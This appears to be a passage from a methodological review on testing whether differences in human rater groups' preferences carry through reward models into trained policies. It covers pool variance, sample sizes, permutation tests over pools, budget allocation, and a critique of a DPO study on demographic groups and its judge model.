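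| 10% | 0.647 (28%) | 0.706 (32%) | 0.194 (11%) | 0.293 (29%) |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 (31%) | 0.277 (25%) |
| 20% | 0.673 (24%) | 0.725 (31%) | 0.296 (32%) | 0.270 (23%) |
| Trained on the formulas | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

The shared layer helped most when the minority was small, and MaxMin did better in mathematics once the minority supplied at least 15% of the data. A drop in MaxMin's mathematics score, from 0.239 to 0.137 as the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%, suggests caution about these results. More data from a group shouldn't lower its score that much, so the error margins of 0.002 to 0.003 that Mukherjee and colleagues give for these scores probably leave out variation between training runs.

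Sharing a layer between reward models would be a mistake in a comparison of rater groups, because each group's model would then depend partly on the other group's ratings. Sharing is sensible for a developer who wants to serve a small group.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, also trained reward models specialised by group, with groups defined by users' preferences, and then combined the models into one. On one dataset, an ordinary reward model predicted 79% of the majority's choices and 31% of the minority's. The combined model predicted 79% and 74%.

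Constructed groups are useful because the researcher knows each group's true preferences and can measure how much of a difference survives training. They can't show whether real liberals and conservatives differ enough to matter. They also contain almost no pool variance, since every simulated rater in a group follows the same instruction or formula. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, the sorting procedure placed every user in the correct group after four rounds. Real demographic groups overlap far more, and in the experiments described earlier, traits such as age and gender barely helped predict new annotators' ratings.

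An experimenter can still use a constructed group to check the method. If a planted difference of ten percentage points doesn't reach the policy through training, then finding no difference between the policies of two real groups is weak evidence that the groups are alike.

### Following a planted bias into the policy

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues deliberately created such a difference in *From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026). Their models recommended one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Each person's description came in two versions that differed only in name and pronouns. A language model supplied the original preference labels for the two recommendations, and the researchers then flipped each label that went against the gender stereotype with probability 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

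At each of the six levels, the researchers trained five neural reward models, ranging from small ones to one with 27 billion parameters, on the same 400 pairs. They used each reward model to select one response for each of 2,000 new prompts, then fine-tuned a policy on the selected responses. They repeated this with three base models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, and tested the policies on 200 new job cases.

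As the bias in the labels increased, policies trained with the neural reward models made substantially more stereotyped recommendations. They also recommended films along gender lines more often, even though none of the training examples were about films. Raters' preferences on one subject can therefore change a policy's behaviour on another, so a comparison of rater groups should include test prompts on subjects that people didn't rate.

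Only the labels changed between levels, and each level kept all the flips from the level below, so the set-up is close to the ideal comparison, in which two pools rate identical pairs. Gaebler and colleagues trained each setting once, with seed 0, and their intervals account only for variation in the test prompts. A single gap between neighbouring levels could therefore be training noise, but a steady rise over six levels, with several reward models and all three base models, is much harder to explain by seed variation.

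However, the planted differences were large. Between 52% and 58% of the original labels matched the stereotype, so even the lowest level of label flipping raised that share by about nine percentage points, and the highest raised it to 100%. The policies were also trained on selected responses rather than with reinforcement learning, which may have strengthened weak preferences as described above.

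How much the policy changed depended heavily on the type of reward model. Gaebler and colleagues also used a reward that was a weighted sum of 89 scores for specific behaviours, such as overstating certainty. One score measured whether a response treated people differently because of their gender, but none measured which gender benefited. Policies trained with this reward changed little as the bias increased. If a reward model cannot represent what two groups disagree about, their policies can be similar despite a real difference in their ratings.

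### Reward models for real groups

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, notes that for all training methods of this kind, it is unclear which human differences survive optimization. The most direct test would be to train explicit reward models on the ratings of separate groups of people, train policies with them, and repeat both stages. As of December 2026, no published study appears to do all of this.

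The nearest work covers the first stage. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models fine-tuned for seven countries on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of conversations with language models. The test choices came from people whose ratings were not used in training. The original general reward model predicted 58.6% of these choices on average, and versions fine-tuned on all of a country's own pairs predicted 62.1%. Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 60.9% for Mexico but fell from 64.1% to 61.8% for South Africa.

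Oh and colleagues then developed a method that focuses on pairs where a country's raters disagree with the general model, but downweights the strongest disagreements. A tuned version reached 63.4%. This is an improvement for a developer, but the method would complicate a comparison of groups because it drops many of the preferences a country shares with everyone else and gives less weight to its most distinctive ones.

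Even the simple gain of 3.5 points may not reflect national preferences, because fine-tuning on any country's PRISM data could make a reward model better at scoring PRISM's kind of conversation. Training each country's reward model on the same amount of data and testing it on every other country's raters would separate the two explanations before anyone trains a policy.

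## How many pools and training runs are needed

An experimenter who trains reward models and policies on real groups' ratings must decide how many times to repeat each stage. The answer depends on how much variation each stage adds. With a term for evaluation error, the earlier equation for one policy's result becomes

$$Y = \mu_{\text{group}} + u_{\text{pool}} + e_{\text{reward}} + e_{\text{policy}} + e_{\text{eval}}.$$

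For a refusal rate, evaluation error is the difference between the rate on this test and the rate over an unlimited supply of similar prompts.

Suppose the experimenter recruits $P$ pools from each group, trains $S$ reward models on each pool's ratings, and trains $T$ policies with each reward model. Each group's average then contains $P$ pool deviations, $PS$ reward-model deviations, and $PST$ deviations for policies and for evaluation. Averaging $n$ independent deviations divides their variance by $n$, and the variances of the two groups' averages add up, so

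$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y_A-\bar Y_B) = 2\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{pool}}^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{reward}}^2}{PS}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{policy}}^2+\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{PST}\right).$$

Adding pools reduces every noise term because $P$ divides all of them. Raising $S$ or $T$ does not change the pool term. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* makes the same point about trials that treat some patients in clusters, where adding clusters reduces both parts of the variance but making them larger reduces only one.

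In a hypothetical example, the standard deviations of the refusal rate are 0.02 (two percentage points) for pools, 0.015 for reward models, 0.01 for policies and 0.005 for evaluation.

| Layout in each group | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| One pool, one reward model, one policy | 0.039 |
| One pool, four reward models, one policy from each | 0.031 |
| One pool, unlimited reward models and policies | 0.028 |
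| Four freshly recruited pools, one reward model and one policy from each | 0.019 |

With four runs per group, spreading the runs over four new pools instead of one cuts the standard error from 0.031 to 0.019. Adding more runs on a single pool cannot bring it below 0.028.

### Test prompts are not replicates

Many studies calculate an interval by resampling the test prompts, which measures only evaluation error. In the example, with one policy per group, this method would give a standard error of 0.007 for the difference and a 95% interval of about ±0.014, but the true standard error is 0.039. Even if the groups' ratings had identical effects, the interval would exclude zero in about 72% of experiments. Adding prompts makes this worse because it narrows the interval without reducing the noise from raters and training.

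Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for treating repeated measurements of one sample as independent samples. Kulkarni, Wang and Bertozzi (2022), in *Analyzing nested experimental designs*, give the example of researchers who photograph several parts of one sample and count each photograph as a separate sample. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, applies the same reasoning to language models. It uses the training seed as the unit of analysis because testing a model on 200 questions is not equivalent to training with 200 seeds.

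*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) trained three scoring models with different seeds and found that resampling both seeds and prompts gave wider intervals than resampling prompts alone, although the effects stayed above zero. Including seeds is an improvement, but if every seed uses the same raters' data, the wider interval still omits pool variance. Both end-to-end studies described later also omit it. Sana and colleagues resample a judge model's rankings, while Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, combine results from seven base models trained on the same people's ratings.

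Prompts still matter for evaluation error itself. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits it into variance between questions and variance between a model's answers to the same question. With $Q$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the variance of a policy's average score is

$$\frac{1}{Q}\left(\sigma_{\text{question}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{K}\right).$$

Estimating a refusal rate near 10% with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 3,600 prompts, each answered once. When all policies answer the same prompts, differences in how often the prompts provoke refusals largely cancel when the groups are compared. But the group effect may be larger on some prompts than on others, so the estimate still depends on which prompts were chosen. All the runs share this error, so reducing it takes more prompts rather than more runs.

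### When the number of raters is fixed

The gain from four pools in the table depended on recruiting new people for each one. Splitting an existing set of raters doesn't have the same effect, because smaller pools vary more. If raters' quirks average out as votes do, the variance of a pool of $n$ raters is $\tau^2/n$, where $\tau$ describes how much individual raters differ in their effect on the model. Dividing $N$ raters into $P$ pools gives each pool a variance of $\tau^2P/N$, and averaging over the $P$ pools brings it back to

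$$\frac{1}{P}\cdot\frac{\tau^2 P}{N} = \frac{\tau^2}{N}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation of 0.02 was for pools of 200 raters. Pools of 50 would then have a standard deviation of 0.04, and the average of four such pools would again have a standard deviation of 0.02. With four runs per group, the standard error is 0.031, the same as with one pool of 200.

Splitting the rater pool lets the experimenter discover that the standard error is 0.031. With four runs on one undivided pool, the experimenter would see only the spread between those runs and calculate 0.013.

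Splitting 200 raters into four pools of 50 leaves each dataset with a quarter of the preference pairs, so the base model influences the reward model more and seeds may matter more. The group effect may also differ, because a model trained on 50 people's ratings may change less than one trained on 200 people's. One compromise is to train the main models on all 200 people's ratings and use the four small pools only to estimate pool variance, halving their standard deviation to get the value for 200 raters. This takes extra runs and assumes that, after training, the standard deviation still falls with the square root of the number of raters, which may not hold.

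Sana and colleagues trained on a single panel drawn by lot and note that averaging over several independent panels would reduce the variance. But if the panels are all drawn from one existing list, their average can't be more typical of the population than the list is.

### Calculating the sample size

The difference between two averages of $n$ independent results has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A result counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to pass that mark, the true difference $\Delta$ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting $\Delta = (1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

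$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

results per arm. With $\sigma=0.02$ and $\Delta=0.035$, the formula gives 5.1, so the experimenter needs six runs per arm.

Experimenters with small samples need slightly more runs because they also have to estimate $\sigma$ from the data. A t-test would detect the difference about 78% of the time with six runs per arm and about 85% with seven. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains such calculations to deep reinforcement learning researchers and warns that they can mislead when the data break the test's assumptions.

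Most mistakes come from the choice of $\sigma$. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, stresses that a claim about the number of seeds requires the spread between independent runs, not the spread between prompts or between successive checkpoints of one run. A claim about groups requires the spread between results from different pools, which includes the training noise. For the invented standard deviations and a difference of 0.035, the choice matters a great deal:

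| What varies between the results used to calculate $\sigma$ | $\sigma$ | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts only | 0.005 | 1 |
| Reward model, policy and evaluation, with one pool | 0.019 | 5 |
| Everything, with a new pool for each run | 0.027 | 10 |

Five runs on one pool per group would test only whether those two pools differ. To compare liberals and conservatives in general, the experimenter needs ten pools per group, or eleven with the small-sample correction. The earlier figure of six pools applies only if complete results from different pools have a standard deviation of 0.02.

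Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Verma calculates that, with a standard deviation of five points between seeds, detecting a five-point difference takes 16 seeds per arm, a three-point difference 44, and a two-point difference about 99. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses its measured standard deviation of 4.4 points and 90% power, which changes the 0.84 in the formula to 1.28. It calculates that its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take 11 seeds per arm to detect and an effect of 3.2 points would take 40, both more than its budget allowed.

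The experimenter also needs a value of $\sigma$ before running the experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot with about ten seeds and deciding on the smallest difference worth detecting. For rater groups, the pilot has to contain several pools. With four pools per group and normally distributed results, the true $\sigma$ could be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate. The required number of pools could therefore be anywhere from less than half to nearly five times the calculated number, so it is safer to plan with a $\sigma$ above the estimate.

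Four pools per group are also too few for the main experiment in this example, which would detect a difference of 0.035 only about a third of the time. If it detected no difference, a typical 95% interval would extend about 0.047 on either side of the estimate, too wide to show that the groups are alike.

### A permutation test over pools

A permutation test does not assume that results are normally distributed. The experimenter averages the runs from each pool and calculates the difference between the groups. If the groups' ratings have the same effect, the labels "liberal" and "conservative" are interchangeable. The experimenter therefore recalculates the difference for every way of dividing the pools into two sets of the same sizes as the original groups. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

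In the earlier example, the liberal pools had refusal rates of 12%, 9%, 13% and 10%, and the conservative pools had rates of 9%, 11%, 7% and 9%. Eight pools divide into two sets of four in 70 ways. In 14 of these, the mean rates differ by at least the observed two points, so p = 0.20.

The number of ways to divide the pools into two groups limits how small the p-value can be. Even if every liberal pool had a higher refusal rate than every conservative one, the real division and the one with the labels swapped would both count toward the p-value.

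| Pools per group | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

Three pools per group can never reach the 5% level, however large the effect. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend at least five units per treatment.

In a permutation test, the experimenter has to shuffle whole pools. Shuffling individual runs would produce many more possible divisions and smaller p-values, but it would wrongly treat runs that share raters as independent. Kulkarni and colleagues likewise say that researchers running laboratory experiments should shuffle the units that received the treatment. If the question is about training recipes, the units can be individual runs, and shuffling is still useful. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a 6.9-point effect of training recipe, smaller than the 7.7-point range between its three seeds, but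 a permutation test across 15 independently trained models gave p = 0.0008.

If the pools are matched in pairs, for instance because A1 and B1 rated one batch of items and A2 and B2 another, the experimenter instead swaps labels only within pairs. With $n$ pairs, the smallest possible p-value is $2/2^n$, so reaching the 5% level takes at least six pairs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses this version for pairs of runs with the same seed. It notes that the test requires the labels within each pair to be interchangeable, which equal averages don't guarantee. The unpaired test needs a similar condition. If one group's pools have less data or vary more, a small p-value may reflect that instead of a difference in averages.

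Mixed models, which estimate the variance at each level directly, are a common alternative. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, most studies that use mixed models have more than 20 clusters, and the models can give too many or too few false positives when there are only a few clusters. *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* adds that how well small-sample corrections work often depends on a correlation structure that researchers don't know.

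Kulkarni and colleagues offer a way around the limit for three units. Their method resamples the measurements within each unit before each shuffle, creating many slightly different versions of the data. In their simulations, it kept false positives near the intended rate and gave p = 0.043 in an experiment with three units per treatment. For rater pools, it would resample the runs within each pool. But one or two runs per pool leave little to resample, and the finer p-values don't come from additional raters, so results from a fourth and fifth pool would be more convincing.

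Testing several behaviours requires a stricter significance threshold for each one. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with two behaviours each p-value must be below 0.025. A comparison with four pools per group can't produce a p-value that low.

### Dividing a budget

Money spent on repeating runs is money not spent on new pools. Let a pool cost $c_{\text{pool}}$ to recruit and pay, and let a run, meaning a reward model and a policy, cost $c_{\text{run}}$. With $m$ runs per pool, each group costs $P(c_{\text{pool}}+m\,c_{\text{run}})$ and its average has a variance of $(\sigma_{\text{pool}}^2+\sigma_{\text{run}}^2/m)/P$. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

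$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{pool}}}{c_{\text{run}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{pool}}^2}}.$$

Expensive pools and noisy runs favour more runs per pool. Cheap pools and large differences between them favour more pools.

Medical researchers use an equivalent rule. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* works through a trial in which each subject costs 60 and each measurement costs 10. The trial costs 12,180 in total with one measurement per subject, 8,400 with four, and 9,660 with eight. The rule gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per subject. The trial costs only slightly more with three measurements per subject than with four, so an approximate answer is good enough.

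For rater pools, Ali and colleagues provide a real price. They paid 1,095 people about $6,000 in total to rate five responses each on five scales, or roughly $1.10 per response. At that rate, a pool of 50 people who each rate 50 responses costs about $2,700. Suppose that a run costs $200 and that the variances are those of the invented example, 0.0004 for pools and 0.00035 for everything else. Then

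$$m = \sqrt{\frac{2700}{200}\times\frac{0.00035}{0.0004}} \approx 3.4.$$

Three or four runs per pool would be about equally good. For the same money, the standard error would be about 13% larger with one run per pool and about 9% larger with ten.

The answer is different for large reinforcement learning runs, such as the PPO runs mentioned earlier, which took about 1,500 processor-hours each. At an assumed $3 per hour, a run costs about $4,600 and the rule gives 0.7 runs per pool, so the experimenter should train one policy per pool and spend the rest of the budget on recruitment. One run per pool mixes pool variance with training noise, but a test that treats each pool as one result doesn't need to separate them. If the recommended number of runs per pool leaves money for fewer than four pools, the experimenter should cut runs, because a permutation test with so few pools would be useless.

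The same rule applies with reward models in place of pools and policies in place of runs. Training a policy usually takes more compute than training a reward model, so the rule generally gives one policy per reward model.

### Cheaper substitutes for full training

The required number of runs is proportional to $(\sigma/\Delta)^2$, so a method that uses less compute per run needs more runs if it shrinks the group effect relative to the noise. If a small model uses a tenth of the compute per run but shows half the effect with the same noise, the experiment needs four times as many runs and still saves 60% of the compute. It also needs four times as many pools unless the experimenter reuses raters, and recruiting the extra raters can cost as much as the compute saved.

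Experiments on small models may well understate differences between training conditions. In Sana and colleagues' experiments, one gap was 0.038 places in a five-model ranking for a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.076 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The order of the conditions was the same at both sizes. The experiments used one panel and no repeated seeds, so the growth could be partly noise. Small models are therefore useful for finding which groups and behaviours deserve a larger experiment. A clear result supports a claim about small models, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect in a large one.

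Adapters reduce the memory needed for training, which let Ali and colleagues cover base models with up to 14 billion parameters. But adapters also restrict how the weights can change, so a preference that requires a different kind of change may show up weakly or not at all. A result obtained with adapters applies only to adapter training until a few runs that train all the weights confirm it. Such runs may be feasible, since Sana and colleagues did one with DPO for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor.

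Storing a model's weights in a 4-bit format also saves memory and may reduce noise. Verma found that the standard deviation between seeds was about a third as large as with 16-bit weights, which cut the number of seeds needed for one claim from 56 to six or seven. Comparisons between rater groups would need fewer seeds only if the group effect doesn't shrink along with the noise, and 4-bit weights don't reduce pool variance.

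Choosing the best of several responses requires no policy training. The experimenter can save one set of responses from the starting model and use each pool's reward model to choose from it, so each extra reward model needs only its own training and some scoring. The drawback is that this method exaggerates weak preferences, as described earlier. Suppose that half of the starting model's responses are lists, that group A's reward model scores lists 0.05 higher than other responses, and that group B's scores them 0.05 lower. If the responses' scores don't otherwise differ, the ideal policies at $\beta=1$ would write lists 51% of the time for group A and 49% for group B, while choosing the best of four responses would give 94% and 6%.

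A different random seed could easily produce a gap of 0.05, so selecting responses with the reward models magnifies noise too. Selection supports a claim about which responses the groups' reward models favour, but a claim about trained policies requires training policies for at least a few pools from each group to check that the difference appears in the same direction.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from the spread in scores across the last few checkpoints of one run when training with several seeds would take too much compute. This can reveal a test whose scores fluctuate a lot, but the spread can't serve as $\sigma$ in the sample-size formula because checkpoints from one run share their seed and their raters. Averaging each run's score over its last few checkpoints is a safer use of them, which smooths out some noise but requires extra testing.

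### What to fix in advance

Before the first run, the experimenter should write down one main behaviour, the prompts and scoring method for measuring it, and the smallest difference worth detecting. With few pools, adding a second main behaviour can make statistical significance impossible to reach, so it is best to treat other behaviours as exploratory.

The plan should also state the number of pools and seeds, how raters are assigned to pools, the training settings, and whether the test is paired or unpaired. An experimenter who tests after four pools and recruits more only if p is above 0.05 gets a second chance at a false positive. The number of pools should therefore stay fixed, or the test should correct for the repeated testing.

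Researchers also need to decide in advance how to handle failed runs. If one liberal run collapses, choosing afterwards whether to drop it could determine the result. One workable rule is to repeat a run only for reasons that don't depend on its outcome, such as a hardware crash, and to treat both arms the same way. If a run collapses without such a cause, its model stays in the average.

Finally, the plan should specify what result would count as success. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* set success thresholds before its reinforcement learning stage. Training increased the model's rate of obeying an instruction to think in English by 9.1 points, which the paper reports as a real improvement that fell short of the threshold.

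## Models trained on ratings from different demographic groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* reports an experiment that collected ratings from real people and used DPO to train policies on them. Between September 2024 and January 2025, Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people through the survey platform Prolific, 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany (seven didn't give a country).

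The participants rated only responses about gender. The researchers took prompts from existing tests of bias and safety, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and generated responses with an uncensored 7-billion-parameter model. For some responses, they first told the model to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. Each participant rated five responses, chosen at random from 1,761, on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 5,475 ratings on each scale, or about three per response. Raters disagreed on 85% of the responses.

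The groups' ratings differed modestly. In a regression that adjusted for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. If 40% of liberals called a response emotionally aware, 27% higher odds would mean that about 46% of conservatives did.

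For each of these three comparisons, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and trained one policy on each set, using DPO with adapters. They repeated this on seven base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then served as the judge model. It scored each response's toxicity from 0 to 1 and gave a yes-or-no verdict on emotional awareness, so a difference of 0.05 in emotional awareness means five more responses in every hundred. These are the differences pooled over the seven base models:

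| Ratings compared | Outcome | Difference | p | Result on the other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 | No significant effect on toxicity (p = 0.50) |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 | No significant effect on toxicity (p = 0.88) |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 | No significant effect on emotional awareness (p = 0.86) |

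Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083 over the untrained base models, so the two group differences on that outcome are more than half as large as the effect of training. The gender difference in toxicity is small compared with the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's toxicity ratings.

The way the researchers prepared the toxicity ratings changed the result more than the raters' gender did:

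| Toxicity ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to agree or disagree | −0.198 |
| Majority vote for each response | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

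Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority voting, and they conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging also removes disagreement, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. With about three raters and five possible answers, many responses have no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Majority voting therefore often amounted to picking one rater, and the two methods gave nearly the same result. Keeping only unanimous responses left about 260 of the 1,761. The amount of data and the noise in it could explain most of the differences in this table, and both could also differ between two rater groups.

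### From single ratings to pairs

DPO needs preference pairs, but participants rated one response at a time. According to the supplement, the preferred response in each pair is the one participants rated higher on the dimension in question. The supplement doesn't specify which ratings the researchers compared or how many pairs each arm had. Arms with equal numbers of ratings could still have different numbers of pairs, because tied ratings have no preferred response.

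Different people must have rated the two responses in most pairs. If each prompt had at most five responses, one for each kind of instruction, random assignment would have shown one person two responses to the same prompt only about 25 times in the whole study. Suppose one response deserves a 4 and another a 3. If a strict person rates the first and a lenient person rates the second, the scores can come out as 3 and 4, which reverses the pair. Differences in strictness within a group therefore add label noise, which wouldn't happen if one person had rated both responses.

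The arms also covered different responses, because each person saw only five from the shared pool of 1,761. The next table is based on the assumption that the smaller group in each comparison contributed all its ratings. Its last two columns are estimates based on random assignment.

| Comparison | People in the smaller group | Ratings per arm | Responses covered per arm | Share also covered by the other arm |
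|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 510 | 2,550 | about 1,350 | 76% |
| Liberals and conservatives | 208 | 1,040 | about 790 | 45% |
| White and Black participants | 138 | 690 | about 570 | 32% |

In the comparison by ethnicity, about two-thirds of the responses in one arm were missing from the other. The arms may also have had different numbers of raters. If the researchers sampled 690 individual ratings from the 748 White participants, those ratings came from about 480 people, compared with 138 in the other arm, so individual raters' quirks would average out much better in the White arm.

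### Why the stricter group's policy scored better

Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the policies trained on their ratings scored lower on it. The gender result looks more intuitive, since women saw more toxicity and their ratings produced a less toxic policy. But in all three comparisons, the more critical group's ratings led to the policy that GPT-4o-mini scored better.

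General leniency can't explain this, because adding a point to every rating doesn't change which response wins each pair. Likewise, strictness towards every response would not have made the policy trained on women's ratings less toxic, so the gender result needs explaining as much as the other two.

Leniency could still matter if it created more ties at the top of the scale. If liberals called 70% of responses emotionally aware, conservatives, with 27% higher odds, would call 75% of them aware. With yes-or-no ratings, 42% of random pairs rated by liberals would have a winner, compared with 38% of those rated by conservatives. That is a loss of about a tenth of the pairs, and the loss should be smaller on a five-point scale. This seems too small to explain the observed difference between the two policies. If their average gain in emotional awareness matched the 0.083 from training on everyone's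 ratings, the liberal policy gained about 0.108 and the conservative one 0.059.

Noisier labels are another possible explanation, because noise shrinks the reward gaps that a model learns in training. The paper reports agreement within groups only for toxicity, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.39 for liberals and 0.33 for conservatives, as the noise explanation would predict. But it was higher for Black participants (0.44) than for White participants (0.35), and it was 0.38 for both women and men. The figure for Black participants is uncertain because probably only about a hundred responses had ratings from two or more of them.

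The policies' toxicity scores allow a better test. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings also lowered toxicity, by about 0.146. If the conservatives' labels were only a noisier version of the liberals', the conservative policy should have done worse on both emotional awareness and toxicity. Its toxicity would have been about 0.086 higher if the two outcomes moved in proportion. That difference should have been easy to detect if the standard error was close to those for the main results, which were between 0.01 and 0.02. But the p-value was 0.50, and it was 0.88 for the comparison by ethnicity. The two outcomes need not move in exact proportion, but this is fairly strong evidence against any explanation in which one arm trained less effectively, whether because of noise, ties or a shortage of pairs. The test is useless for gender, because the expected difference in emotional awareness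 is only about 0.01.

A more promising explanation is leniency towards particular responses. Suppose that 60% of both groups call the warm responses emotionally aware, while 20% of liberals and 32% of conservatives say the same of the blunt ones. With equal numbers of each kind, the average is 46% for conservatives and 40% for liberals, which matches the measured odds ratio. When a warm response is paired with a blunt one and ties are left out, the warm one wins 86% of the time among liberals and 76% among conservatives. Conservatives in this example give higher ratings but have a weaker preference for warmth, so a policy trained on their ratings would become less warm than one trained on liberals' ratings.

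This could also leave toxicity unchanged if the responses that conservatives rate leniently are blunt but not abusive. The ratings fit that condition, since neither conservatives nor Black participants differed significantly from the comparison group on toxicity. The existing data could test the idea further. The published regression allows average ratings to vary with the instruction given to the model, but it assumes that conservatives are equally lenient on all five kinds of response. Fitting a separate shift in conservatives' ratings for each kind would show whether their leniency is concentrated on some of them, such as the responses written from a patriarchal point of view.

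### The judge's idea of emotional awareness

The other remaining possible explanation is that the policies became emotionally aware in ways that GPT-4o-mini doesn't detect. If conservatives and liberals differ on what makes a response emotionally aware, each policy could be better by its own raters' standard, and GPT-4o-mini's judgement would depend on which group's standard it matched.

Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but with so few responses the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. More importantly, overall agreement doesn't show which responses the judge gets wrong. Suppose two policies are each emotionally aware in half of their responses. If the judge misses 10% of these for one policy and 20% for the other, because the second expresses concern in a less familiar style, their scores will differ by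 five points, which is the size of the reported effects.

Judge models' ratings seem to match some groups' standards more closely than others'. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate how intimate, offensive or polite texts were, and compared the models' answer probabilities with the ratings of 971 people. When the prompt contained no demographic information, most of the instruction-tuned models came closer to White annotators than to Black ones. The gap for these models averaged 0.047 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one step on the five-point rating scale. They also cite a similar finding for two proprietary models. Such a difference would favour the policy trained on White participants' ratings, but the study did not test emotional awareness or cover politics.

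The evidence on gender is mixed. Occhipinti and colleagues found gaps between men and women of less than 0.01. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), models answered legal questions about what is reasonable more like men, and more like White, older and better-educated people. In *StereoTales* (2026), models were more lenient than people overall but rated gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful, by 0.12 points. Since all of Ali and colleagues' prompts concern gender, GPT-4o-mini may have shared the women's stricter view, but these three results don't consistently support that.

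Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten more recent models on toxicity ratings, varying the prompt and the scale, and found that results depended most on which model did the judging. With a minimal prompt, the judges' average scores differed from people's by 0.21 points on a scale from 1 to 7. This equals 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same size as the gender effect. An error that affects both arms equally cancels, but a small difference in error between the arms could produce an effect of that size. Detailed prompts with examples reduced the error to 0.12 points. The toxicity prompt in Ali and colleagues' study had a one-sentence definition and no examples.

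Scoring the policies' responses again with several judge models wouldn't remove a bias that most models share. Telling the judge to answer as a member of a given group is also risky, because Occhipinti and colleagues found that such instructions tended to move models' ratings further from those of minority groups. A more direct check, which needs no new participants, is to have GPT-4o-mini score the original 1,761 responses and see whether its scores agree better with the liberals' ratings or the conservatives', and likewise for the other groups. If its scores on emotional awareness agree better with those of liberal and White participants, the next step would be to have new people from each group compare the two policies' responses without knowing which policy wrote which.

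### Seven base models and one pool per group

To combine the seven base models, Ali and colleagues used a random-effects meta-analysis, a method that medical researchers developed for pooling clinical trials. If $\theta_i$ is the difference on base model $i$, the pooled difference is a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2+\tau^2}.$$

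Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance within a base model and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the effect between base models. The supplement doesn't explain how the researchers calculated $\sigma_i^2$. It probably covers only the test prompts, since the policies answered without random sampling and there is no sign of repeated training runs. The supplement lists 17 fine-tuned versions of each base model. Two of them, the five-point run and the full-dataset run, have identical scores on all seven base models and are evidently the same run under two names. (The list for the smallest model seems to contain a second five-point run with a different score, but this is where the other lists have the three-point run, so the label is probably a mistake.)

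Even without repeated seeds, the p-values roughly allow for seed variation. Each base model had its own training runs, so seed noise widens the spread of the seven differences, and the method counts that spread through $\tau^2$. The p-values are somewhat too small, because the method treats the spread among seven results as if it were known exactly. Correcting for this would raise them to about 0.04 for politics and 0.02 for ethnicity and gender. The base models are also less varied than their number suggests, since at least three are versions of Llama 3 and all seven are uncensored.

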